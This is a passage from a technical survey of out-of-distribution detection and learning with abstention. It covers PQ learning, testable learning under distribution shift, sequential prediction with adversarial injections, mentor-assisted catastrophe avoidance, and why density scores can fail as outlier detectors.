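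The harder case is a training set with no positive inputs, which Goldwasser and colleagues liken to anomaly detection. Then h labels everything negative, and the true interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training inputs or beyond the outermost ones. With 1,000 training inputs there are 1,001 such gaps, and the labels don't show which one contains the interval. A learner that could not see test inputs would have to abstain in every gap or leave some gap that an adversary could fill with test inputs. A learner with a batch can limit abstention to gaps that hold more than a share ε of it. For ε = 0.05, there are at most 19 of these. If the true interval lies in one of them, it causes no errors; otherwise, it causes errors on at most 5% of the batch.

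The false alarm rate is moderate. If P is continuous and the adversary fills the 19 gaps with the most ID probability, those gaps together hold about 9% of P on average, or about 1.4% with 10,000 training inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version, URejectron, that doesn't need training labels. It looks for any two rules in C that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and rejects the test inputs where they disagree. This is closer to a standard out-of-distribution detector, and it works alongside a classifier that somebody else has trained. It can reject more than necessary, because it also rejects inputs where the labels would have ruled out one of the two rules.

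### How much data the guarantee needs

Setting ε to balance the two kinds of failure makes both roughly √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The full PQ theorem bounds the false-alarm rate by

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

and the error on Q by 2ε*. For intervals, where d = 2, with δ = 0.05, ten thousand training inputs and as many test inputs guarantee false alarms on at most 13% of ID inputs and errors on at most 26% of test inputs. A million of each bring these down to about 1.5% and 3.1%. Ordinary supervised learning has an error of about d/n, again up to logarithms, so halving the error takes about twice the data there and four times the data here.

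No algorithm can avoid this in general. For every d, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension d in which, for any learner, some rule makes the errors and false alarms add up to at least a constant times √(d/n). P and Q are fixed in this construction, and the learner may know them, so extra unlabelled test inputs don't help. If an adversary chooses the batch of m test inputs, the bound becomes a constant times √(d/min(m, n)), so increasing the number of training examples beyond m doesn't lower it.

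For rejections among the test inputs themselves, the general bound is

Pr_Q[x is rejected] ≤ Pr_P[x is rejected] + TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If 90% of the test inputs still come from P, the distance is at most 0.1, and the system rejects at most ten percentage points more of them than it would of ID inputs. If P and Q do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound says nothing. A second bound helps when they overlap but in different proportions. Among inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P, rejected ones make up at most Λ times the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, inputs that have become up to ten times more common add at most 10% to the share of test inputs rejected.

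### Why the impossibility theorems still stand

PQ learning works for every pair P and Q. This is consistent with the theorems of Fang and colleagues and of Garov and Chaudhuri, which concern a different task in which the learner has different information.

In the gapped worlds of Garov and Chaudhuri, every OOD input is the same point y, which lies in a gap too narrow for the learner to find. A batch of test inputs reveals y, because if π = 0.5, half of the batch sits at y, where there are no training data. The proof requires two worlds that produce the same data, so it doesn't apply once the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs, which differ between the worlds.

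A batch of test inputs helps less with the no-free-lunch construction, where the OOD inputs are scattered over N points and a test input at a point missing from the training data could well be either ID or OOD. PQ learning still works in this case because it makes an assumption about the labelling rule. If the labels follow an interval, the training sample determines the correct answer at nearly all the points, so the system can answer without knowing which of them are OOD. The guarantee would disappear if the labels could follow any rule, because the class would then have infinite VC dimension.

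A learner that can abstain can detect where two possible worlds call for different answers without finding out which world it is in. For example, the two power systems of Zheng and colleagues differ only under new conditions. If C contains the rules for both systems, the rules are rivals, and Rejectron abstains on the new conditions once they make up more than a share ε of the batch. Abstaining is safe whichever system is real, and it causes few false alarms because the new conditions rarely occur under P.

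This also means that a PQ learner cannot replace an OOD detector where novelty itself matters. It can accept every OOD input and still satisfy the definition, as long as its answers are correct.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

Rejectron assumes a procedure that finds the rule in C with the fewest errors on any labelled data set. For many simple classes this problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. Fitting the training labels may be easy when some rule fits them perfectly. But to find a rival, Rejectron looks for the best fit to an artificial data set in which the test inputs have the opposite of h's labels, and usually no rule fits that data set perfectly.

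Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by requiring only one decision about the whole test set. In their model, called TDS learning, the learner again has labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs, and it either accepts the test set and returns a classifier or rejects the test set. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability. *Soundness* requires that if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε. *Completeness* requires that the learner accepts if the test distribution equals the training distribution. Completeness is a weak requirement, since a learner can meet it even if it rejects after every shift, including harmless ones.

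One of their methods compares moments, such as averages, variances and correlations, between the test inputs and the training distribution. If the moments differ noticeably, the learner rejects the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution therefore also nearly agree on the test distribution. With Gaussian or uniform training inputs, this method works for several standard classes, including halfspaces, which label points by which side of a plane they lie on. It does not work for every class that is learnable without a shift. For convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner needs time exponential in the number of input coordinates,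 while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly the square root of that number.

A PQ learner, which rejects individual inputs, is easily turned into a TDS learner, which accepts or rejects the whole test set. The new learner rejects the set whenever the PQ learner would have rejected noticeably more than a share ε of the inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse, that an efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution yields an efficient PQ learner for the same class. This is surprising because rejecting individual inputs seems much harder than rejecting a batch.

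Their construction starts by running the TDS learner. If it accepts, its classifier is good on the test distribution, so no inputs need to be rejected. If it tends to reject, the cause must be some difference between test and training inputs, because it would almost always have accepted a batch of training inputs. If the m inputs in a training batch are replaced with test inputs one at a time, the probability of acceptance drops noticeably over the m replacements, so at least one replacement accounts for at least 1/m of the drop. Feeding a new input into that position gives a test that is slightly better than chance at telling whether the input came from the training or the test distribution.

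The rest of the construction combines many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions. The system abstains in regions where training inputs are rare, which causes few false alarms. It can give any answer where test inputs are rare, since errors there add little to the overall test error. If both are common in a region, it runs the TDS learner again on that region alone, and either uses the resulting classifier or obtains a new weak test and divides further. The resulting PQ learner has error and false alarm rates of order ε, and its running time is polynomial in that of the TDS learner and in 1/ε.

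PQ learning of halfspaces was already known to be computationally at least as hard as some long-standing open problems, and the equivalence extends this to TDS learning when the training distribution is arbitrary. The positive results for Gaussian data still hold, but the construction cannot turn them into PQ learners, because it runs the TDS learner on pieces of the training distribution, which are not themselves Gaussian. Other methods can make decisions about individual test inputs under assumptions about the training inputs. For example, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) contains a PQ learner for hypercontractive distributions, a condition that limits how heavy the tails of polynomials can be.

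### What if there is no batch?

A landing aircraft has to act on each camera image as it arrives, so it cannot wait for a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues reply that judging a batch can still be useful after the fact. A platform could run its detector for offensive images once a day and block some images late, and a cluster of odd lung scans could reveal a new disease after the first patients have gone home. This delay is acceptable for content moderation but not for a landing aircraft. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, treat PQ learning as the offline counterpart of a separate problem, in which the learner must decide on one input at a time.

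Computing S from one batch and then using it on later inputs does not protect against an adversary who can examine S. PQ learning guarantees few errors on later inputs from the same Q as the batch, but the adversary can choose inputs from a different distribution after seeing S. The theorem relies on the adversary choosing Q before the learner chooses S.

More informative labels can sometimes replace the batch. Klivans and colleagues (2026) let the learner ask for the correct label of any input it chooses before it sees test data. For halfspaces, an efficient algorithm can then estimate the dividing plane closely enough to know the label of every point far enough from it. The algorithm accepts those points, rescales the remaining training inputs so that a fair share of them lie well away from the plane, and repeats until only a small share is left. It needs no batch, and with high probability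 every answer it gives, on any possible input, is correct. The guarantee therefore holds even if an adversary chooses the test inputs after training. But it requires the correct rule to be exactly a halfspace, and it requires someone who can label arbitrary inputs, including ones that never occur naturally.

### What if the rule changes, or the system rejects nearly everything?

PQ learning assumes that the same f labels the training and test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images, which US law defines by the content of the image alone, and note that f would change if the law did. Such a change can't be detected from unlabelled test inputs, because the training data and the batch are the same whether or not the law has changed. The argument from two worlds therefore applies again in full.

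Goldwasser and colleagues show that even if some rule in C has an error of at most η on both the training and the test distribution, but no rule is perfect, no learner can guarantee both an error rate and a false-alarm rate below √(η/8). With η = 1%, this limit is about 3.5%. TDS learning has a similar limit, which depends on the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in C achieves. The PQ theorem's bound is also useful only if the class is small enough. With a VC dimension of one million, the theorem requires about 20 billion labelled examples to bring the false-alarm rate down to 10%.

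The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a system can meet the definition and still be nearly useless. When P and Q do not overlap, it may reject every test input. The error bound ε is also a share of all test inputs, not just the ones the system answers. If ε is 0.02 and the system rejects 98% of the test inputs, every answer it gives could be wrong. To bound the error rate among the answers, anyone relying on the guarantee would have to divide ε by the share of test inputs the system answers, which can be measured without labels.

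A PQ learner can also reject inputs from some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs that were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data consisted mostly of light-skinned ones. A PQ learner might decline to classify dark-skinned people far more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning in such a case, and recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.

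## Judging inputs one at a time while an adversary adds its own

PQ learning doesn't apply to a system that has to answer each input as it arrives, because there is no batch in which an adversary's inputs would stand out. But if the system finds out the correct answer after each attempt, it can learn as it goes, which learning theorists call sequential prediction. When an adversary adds inputs to the stream, the learner can make two kinds of error, wrong answers and needless abstentions, and it can reduce one by accepting more of the other.

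### Why a fully adversarial sequence is too hard

A threshold rule labels every number below some cutoff 0 and every other number 1. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 and are easy to learn from random inputs. The learner can be unsure only about inputs between the largest number it has seen labeled 0 and the smallest it has seen labeled 1. The nth input falls in this gap only if it is closer to the cutoff than every earlier input on its side, which has probability at most 2/n. Over a million random inputs, this happens at most about 28 times on average.

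An adversary can place every input in the gap. It starts with 0.5, then picks the midpoint of whichever half contains the cutoff, then the midpoint of the remaining quarter, and so on. If coin flips determined the cutoff beforehand, any learner that has to answer will be wrong half the time, and the adversary never runs out of midpoints. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the length of the longest such sequence in which the adversary can make every answer wrong while some rule in the class still fits all the labels. This dimension determines how many mistakes an adversary can force, and it is infinite for thresholds.

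### Never being wrong

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed an early and strict model of a learner that may abstain. An adversary picks every input. The learner either answers or replies "I don't know", and it sees the correct output only when it replies "I don't know". The run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the learner must keep the probability of failure below δ. It must also keep the number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

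One of their examples is an agent that travels through a network in which the cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, with weights the agent isn't given. Suppose it has observed a cost of 3 for a link with features (1, 1, 1) and a cost of 1 for a link with features (1, 0, 0). A link with features (0, 1, 1) must then have a cost of 2, even if the agent has never crossed one like it. The cost of a link with features (0, 0, 1) could be anything, so the agent should reply "I don't know". With d features and no noise, it needs at most d such replies.

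If the class contains finitely many rules, the learner can limit its "I don't know" replies to one fewer than the number of rules, because each reply brings a label that eliminates at least one rule. Thresholds on a line have no such bound, because the adversary's midpoints would force the learner to reply "I don't know" forever.

Forbidding mistakes can force a learner to abstain many times, even when the class is finite. Suppose exactly one of N inputs has the label 1. A learner that guesses 0 until it finds this input makes one mistake, while a learner that may never be wrong might have to abstain N−1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of rules that require several of n yes-or-no features to be present together. A learner that can guess makes at most n+1 mistakes, but one that can't may have to abstain a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes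 compared with roughly a million abstentions.

### The injection model

Goel and colleagues made the problem easier by allowing some mistakes and assuming that the inputs the adversary did not choose are random. Before the first round, the adversary fixes a clean distribution, which serves as the ID distribution, and a correct rule from a known class. In each of T rounds, it decides whether to inject an input, without seeing the clean one that would otherwise arrive. An injected input can be anything. The learner then answers 0 or 1 or abstains, and afterwards sees the correct label. Injected inputs also have correct labels, and the learner is never told which inputs were injected.

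Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, whether the input was clean or injected. An abstention counts only if the input was clean, so the learner isn't penalized for abstaining on injected inputs, however many the adversary adds. Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that the learner can't compute its own abstention error. The learner doesn't have to detect injections, which would be close to impossible from a single input.

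Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that can either guess which branch a program will take and start on it early, or wait until the condition is resolved. The correct branch soon becomes known either way. A wrong guess wastes work and waiting forgoes a speedup, but it doesn't matter if a hostile program runs without the speedup.

For thresholds, a learner can abstain whenever an input falls in the gap. It makes no mistakes, and because injected inputs can only narrow the gap, it abstains on about 28 clean inputs in a million rounds.

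The same caution is useless for intervals. A learner that has seen only 0s would abstain on every new input, because the interval could lie in any gap between earlier inputs. It does much better if it predicts the label of the nearest inputs on both sides whenever they agree. If it wrongly predicts 0, it has found the interval, so it can make this mistake only once. A general method must be able to recognise when a mistake would be this informative.

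### Measuring what is still undecided

V is the set of rules that still fit the labels, and ρ_k(V) is the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from the clean distribution. ρ₁(V) is therefore the probability that the surviving rules disagree about a new clean input. For larger k, ρ_k(V) measures how freely the rules can label several inputs together.

For example, suppose the classifiers are intervals on [0, 1], clean inputs are uniformly distributed, and the learner has seen no labels. Intervals shatter any two distinct points, so ρ₂ = 1. The input 0.9 then arrives. If its label is 1, the remaining intervals all contain 0.9 and shatter only pairs on opposite sides of it, so ρ₂ falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If its label is 0, the remaining intervals shatter only pairs on the same side, so ρ₂ falls to 0.82. The learner answers 0, the label with the larger ρ₂, so a mistake would reduce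 ρ₂ from 1 to 0.18.

Goel and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for a learner that knows the clean distribution. The learner starts with k = d, the VC dimension of the class, and computes what ρ_k would be under each possible label. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so any mistake cuts ρ_k by at least 40%. Once ρ_k falls to T^(−k), the learner moves on to k−1.

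The learner rarely abstains on clean inputs. For ρ_k to stay large under both labels, V must shatter many sets made up of the new input and k clean draws. If the new input is also a clean draw, the probability of shattering such a set is ρ_(k+1), which the learner has already made tiny. The chance of abstaining on a clean input is therefore at most 5/T per round at each level. An adversary can look for inputs that keep both values large, but the learner is not penalized for abstaining on them. Goel and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes by d²·log T and of clean abstentions by 6d.

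The factor d² appears because the learner starts a new count of mistakes at every level. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this by combining all the levels in one weighted potential,

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

where ρ₀ is 1 as long as some rule fits the labels, and β is a number the designer chooses. The learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of the potential, and otherwise gives the label that would leave more. Each mistake then multiplies the potential by at most 3/4. Since it starts at no more than (1+β)^d and never falls below 1,

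mistakes ≤ d·log(1+β) / log(4/3).

When the learner abstains, the potentials for the two labels add up to more than 1.5·Θ. The part above Θ comes from sets that V shatters together with the new input. For a clean input, this part is at most Θ/β on average, because moving up one level multiplies the weight by β. It therefore exceeds Θ/2 with probability at most 2/β, and over T rounds

expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

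For d = 10 and T = β = 1,000,000, the bounds are about 480 mistakes and 2 clean abstentions, compared with about 1,400 and 60 from the formulas of Goel and colleagues. Raising β to a billion lowers the bound on expected clean abstentions to 0.002 and raises the bound on mistakes to about 720. The bound on mistakes holds in every run, even if the adversary is adaptive and injects nearly all the inputs.

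Knowing the clean distribution is a very strong assumption here. In this example, β¹⁰ is 10⁶⁰, so a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ that V shatters ten draws still affects the decision. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, remark that the number of samples needed to estimate such quantities in the obvious way is on the order of T raised to a multiple of d, which is larger than any training set.

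### When the clean distribution is unknown

Edelman and Goel also proved that a learner without this knowledge must do much worse, even for a class of VC dimension 1. For a million rounds, their proof uses a tree with 1,000 levels in which every node has 1,000 children. Each rule in the class assigns 1 to the nodes on one path down from the root and 0 to all others. The adversary chooses a path at random and divides the run into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. The inputs in each block are random children of one node on the path, and each new block uses the node one level down. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary injects the inputs in all the others.

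The inputs and labels look the same whichever block is clean. Suppose the learner meets a child it hasn't seen, and the child on the path has not yet turned up in this block. If it abstains, it adds 1/1,000 to the expected number of clean abstentions, because that is the chance that the block is clean. If it answers 0, it is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000, and it learns nothing from the mistake that helps in later blocks. Either way, the total of mistakes and clean abstentions averages at least about 370, and in general it grows like √T. A learner that knew the clean distribution would know which block was clean and could abstain in the other 999 without adding to the total. For d = 1, Blanchard and colleagues guarantee such a learner at most 48 mistakes and 2 expected clean abstentions.

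A learner could try to remedy this by estimating the shattering probabilities from past inputs, for example by leaving out each one in turn and checking whether the remaining labels determine its label. An adversary can spoil this estimate by injecting many copies of one input. When one copy is left out, the others still determine its label, so the estimated uncertainty falls towards zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

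Blanchard and colleagues therefore replace probability estimates with a sum. For every set of past inputs whose labels could be any combination if the learner forgot them, they add β^(size of the set), this time with a small β. Copies of an old input no longer dilute the sum. Each new input raises it by a factor of at most 1+β, and each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. The sum never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most about 3.5·β·T mistakes.

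The proof bounds the clean abstentions by counting the past inputs on which the learner would have abstained had they arrived last, of which there are at most about 2d/β. If the adversary is oblivious, each of the first i clean inputs is equally likely to have come last, so the learner abstains on the ith with probability at most about 2d/(β·i). For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 rounds and β = √(d/T), the bounds are 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 expected clean abstentions. A refined version that gives older inputs more weight removes a factor of log T from the abstention bound.

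With the refined version, a designer can choose any a from 0 up to 1 and get on the order of T^a mistakes and d·T^(1−a) clean abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues extend the tree argument to show that for some classes of VC dimension d, no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. The best balance makes both counts grow like √(d·T).

This result closed a gap that earlier work had narrowed. Goel and colleagues had reached roughly √T for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, and Edelman and Goel roughly T^(2/3) for lines that divide a plane. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) was the first to cover every class of finite VC dimension d, with about T^(3a) mistakes and d²·T^(1−a) clean abstentions, which balance at T^(3/4) when a = 1/4. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and d,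 these rates are 1,000, 10,000 and about 32,000.

Adaptive adversaries are harder to handle when the clean distribution is unknown. If the clean inputs had come in a different order, an adaptive adversary would have injected different inputs, so the argument about which clean input came last fails. Yu and Blanchard, and also Blanchard and colleagues, give guarantees for classes with finite *reduction dimension*, which limits how many different sets of surviving rules a few labelled examples can produce. Linear classifiers are one such class, and for inputs with p coordinates their bound on clean abstentions is of order p⁵·T^(1−a)·log⁵T. At a million rounds, log⁵T is about 500,000, so the balanced bound is far larger than the number of rounds and becomes informative only in much longer runs. Nobody knows whether a learner can handle an adaptive adversary for every class of finite VC dimension.

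The builders of many real systems start with a clean training set but don't know the exact distribution. One step in the proof for adaptive adversaries covers a learner that has several blocks of N inputs known to be clean. If a training set supplied these blocks at the start, the same analysis would give at most about 2,100 mistakes and 110 expected clean abstentions for d = 10, a million rounds and N = 1,000,000. The number of blocks depends on the reduction dimension, and for classes where that is finite, a large clean training set seems to help nearly as much as knowing the distribution.

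### What these bounds take for granted

The learner has to find out when it answered wrongly. It doesn't need labels for inputs on which it abstained, as Goel and colleagues noted for a known distribution and Blanchard and colleagues proved for an unknown one. But if nobody reports a wrong answer, the learner doesn't update its surviving rules, so an adversary can send the same input again and get the same wrong answer. A processor that guesses branches gets these reports automatically, but a content filter whose decisions nobody reviews is much less likely to get them.

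The correct rule must also belong to a known class of finite VC dimension, and even injected inputs must have correct labels. Heinzler corrected some inaccuracies in the original proofs and studied noisy labels, where a single label is no longer enough to rule out a candidate rule. Her guarantee covers only thresholds. Evaluating the weighted potential also typically takes time exponential in d.

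Finally, the application has to tolerate mistakes. The bound allows 480 in a million rounds, but they could all fall on the first 480 injected inputs, and the adversary decides when to inject those. That may be acceptable for a processor, which loses a little time, but not for a surgical robot.

### Asking for help before an irreversible error

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that may be unable to recover from a single mistake. At each step, the agent observes an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action the mentor would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, but the agent never observes these probabilities. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. Its regret is the mentor's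 chance minus its own.

Even a low average error per step can make catastrophe likely over a long run. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% at each step gets through 10,000 steps only about 37% of the time. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not the average per step, to go to zero as the run gets longer. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

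An agent that learns only from the mentor needs some reason to think that the mentor's advice carries over to other inputs. The *local generalization* assumption is that, at input x, doing what the mentor would do at a similar input x′ is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do at x. The probability of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. If L = 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action from x′ adds at most 0.02 to the probability of catastrophe. The agent doesn't need to know L, and the distance can be measured in any representation of its situation for which the assumption holds.

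This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one. For example, the inputs between 0 and 1 could be divided into 10,000 equal sections, with a coin flip deciding which of two actions is safe in each. The wrong action's risk of catastrophe equals the input's distance from the nearest edge of its section, so local generalization holds with L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections and acts wrongly in about half of those. Wrong actions have an average risk of only 0.000025, but if the inputs are spread evenly, the agent takes about 450,000 of them, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

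The solution is again to restrict the class of rules, which here are the policies the mentor might be following. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of questions both go to zero if this class has finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that no region of the input space is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ. The adversary may adapt the distribution to what the agent has done, but it can't choose exact inputs. This excludes the midpoint strategy against thresholds, as well as any opponent who can bring about one particular state at will.

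Regret is also limited because it compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent meets, not on those the mentor would have met had he been in charge from the start. If the agent gets into a situation that the mentor would have avoided but couldn't escape once in it, the agent's actions there add nothing to its regret.

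## Can a probability score or a set of example outliers replace knowledge of the unseen?

Many detectors score one input at a time, with no batch to compare it with and no later feedback on their decisions. The score is often an estimate of the input's probability under the ID distribution, and the detector flags the input if the score is too low. Such a detector seems to need no assumptions about OOD inputs, because a sufficiently accurate score should be low for anything that the ID distribution rarely produces.

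### What the best test compares

If a designer knows the ID density p (the probability per unit of input space) and the OOD density q exactly, the best detector flags an input x when q(x)/p(x) exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no other detector with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate. Flagging a small region adds false alarms in proportion to p and prevents misses in proportion to q, so a designer who must limit false alarms should flag the regions where q is largest relative to p.

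A detector that uses only p flags x when p(x) is small. If q is constant, ranking inputs by 1/p gives the same order as ranking them by q/p, so thresholding p is the best test for OOD inputs that are spread evenly over the input space. It is also the best test for any other q where q/p falls as p rises. For other OOD distributions, a better test exists.

For example, suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a detector may wrongly flag 5% of them. If it flags the inputs with the lowest density, it flags everything more than 1.96 from zero.

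| OOD distribution | Miss rate when flagging low density | Miss rate of the best test |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 14.9% | 8.8% |
| Normal, mean −3, standard deviation 1 | 14.9% | 8.8% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | nearly 100% | 53% |

For a mean of 3, the best test flags everything above 1.645, and for a mean of −3 it flags everything below −1.645. Each test misses almost every OOD input on the opposite side of zero. In the last row, the OOD inputs are concentrated around zero, where the ID density is highest, and the best test flags only inputs within about 0.063 of zero. Ranking inputs by ID density gives an AUC of about 0.06 here, far worse than guessing, even though the density is exactly right.

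### The same inputs in other coordinates

Whether OOD inputs are "spread evenly" also depends on how they are measured. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, study how density scores change under an invertible relabelling, which describes the same objects with different numbers and loses no information. If f relabels x as f(x), the density at f(x) is p(x)/|f′(x)|, which is lower than p(x) where f stretches the scale and higher where f compresses it.

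Even with a perfect density for the same machine, detectors can rank inputs differently depending on how the sensor reports them. Suppose a sensor records the time between pulses, which ordinarily ranges from one to four seconds, with density proportional to 1/time. The density is 0.72 at one second and 0.18 at four, so a density detector flags long intervals first. If the sensor reports pulses per second instead, the density is 0.72 for the one-second interval and 2.89 for the four-second one, so the detector flags short intervals first. On a logarithmic scale, the density is the same across the whole range, so the detector cannot rank the intervals at all.

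Le Lan and Dinh prove that relabelling the inputs can change their densities almost arbitrarily. If an ID density is positive everywhere on a convex input space, stretching a single coordinate can turn it into practically any continuous positive score. Some methods try to avoid the problem by first mapping the inputs to a standard distribution, such as a normal one, but this doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, a relabelling can swap the densities of any two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. It does this by rotating a small region by half a turn around the midpoint between them, with the rotation fading out towards the region's edge.

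Ordinary image data can have the same problem. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few white ones that are obvious outliers to a human viewer. The near-black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as the white ones, but they are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large, so the two groups have the same density. Using the exact density to find outliers picks out one shade of very dark grey instead of the white pixels.

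The argument depends on a principle that Le Lan and Dinh state openly. With unlimited data and computing power, a detector's output should not change under a continuous invertible relabelling of the inputs. According to appliedAI TransferLab's *perfect density models*, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they did not accept this principle. Their objection is reasonable, since an engineer may choose a representation precisely because differences in it matter. But then the choice of representation is itself an assumption about OOD inputs, and the engineer has to defend it.

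The ratio q/p stays the same under a relabelling, because both densities are divided by the same |f′(x)|. Le Lan and Dinh therefore consider density ratios more promising, but using one still requires choosing q, which they call an explicit guess about how the anomalies are distributed.

### Different distributions with identical scores

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for almost any single score, not just the density, some OOD distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID data. This holds even if the score uses the true ID distribution, so the failure doesn't depend on estimation error. The only condition is that, for a set of score values with positive ID probability, at least two different inputs share each score.

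Among the inputs with a given score, the construction moves some probability from one subset to the rest, which leaves the probability of every score value unchanged. The new distribution differs from the ID distribution, but the detector flags inputs from both equally often at every threshold, so its AUC is 0.5.

For instance, suppose the ID inputs form a round, bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions, centred on the origin, so that their density depends only on distance from the origin. Zhang and colleagues build one OOD distribution by reflecting the points in two opposite quadrants into the other two, which leaves half the plane empty. They build another by moving every point onto a diagonal line at its original distance from the origin. The three sets look clearly different on a plot, but their log densities under the ID distribution are identically distributed.

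Worse OOD distributions exist, such as the narrow one around zero in the table above, but a designer who suspected one could flag unusually high densities as well as low ones. No rule that uses only the score can detect a matched distribution. A batch of test inputs wouldn't help if the detector reduced each input to its score, because a million matched inputs would give the same spread of scores as a million familiar ones. Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, can use a batch because it works with the inputs themselves.

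*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to two OOD distributions that differ from each other and from the ID distribution, yet give the same scores. The score may therefore not separate new classes from image corruption for a designer who wants to respond to them differently. The extension is a small mathematical step, because the original construction includes a free parameter that controls how much probability to move, and each value of it gives a different distribution with the same scores.

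Jaziri and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a vector of statistics measured while a generative model removes noise from the input in stages. A vector leaves fewer matching distributions, because the inputs must agree on every statistic. But the proof also applies to vectors, so some matching distributions remain unless the statistics together determine the input.

These results prove that matched OOD distributions exist, but the OOD distributions met in practice may look nothing like them. The results still rule out a score that works against every OOD distribution, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that scores can be compared only for a stated family of OOD distributions.

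### Why generative models scored unfamiliar images too highly

Deep generative models are neural networks that learn to produce new examples like their training data, and several types also assign a density, or likelihood, to any input. The dispute over these density scores began with surprising experimental results in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), which concluded that comparing the models' likelihoods alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it.

 

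Models trained on CIFAR-10, for example, give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) links this to the simplicity of the house-number images, since density tends to fall as an image's complexity rises.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that familiar inputs lie in the model's *typical set*, which may exclude the inputs with the highest density. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 heads, so a run of 100 heads is still very unlikely. A typicality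 test therefore flags inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the observation that the typical set and the region of highest density may not coincide.

Zhang and colleagues reject the version of this explanation in which even the true CIFAR-10 density is high for house numbers. They think nobody would ever draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, whereas this version implies that the two supports overlap, which would make perfect detection impossible. They also consider the choice of set arbitrary. In the coin example, one could replace a single sequence with 75 heads in the typical set with the all-heads sequence. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, but the all-heads sequence would count as familiar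 and the removed sequence as unfamiliar.

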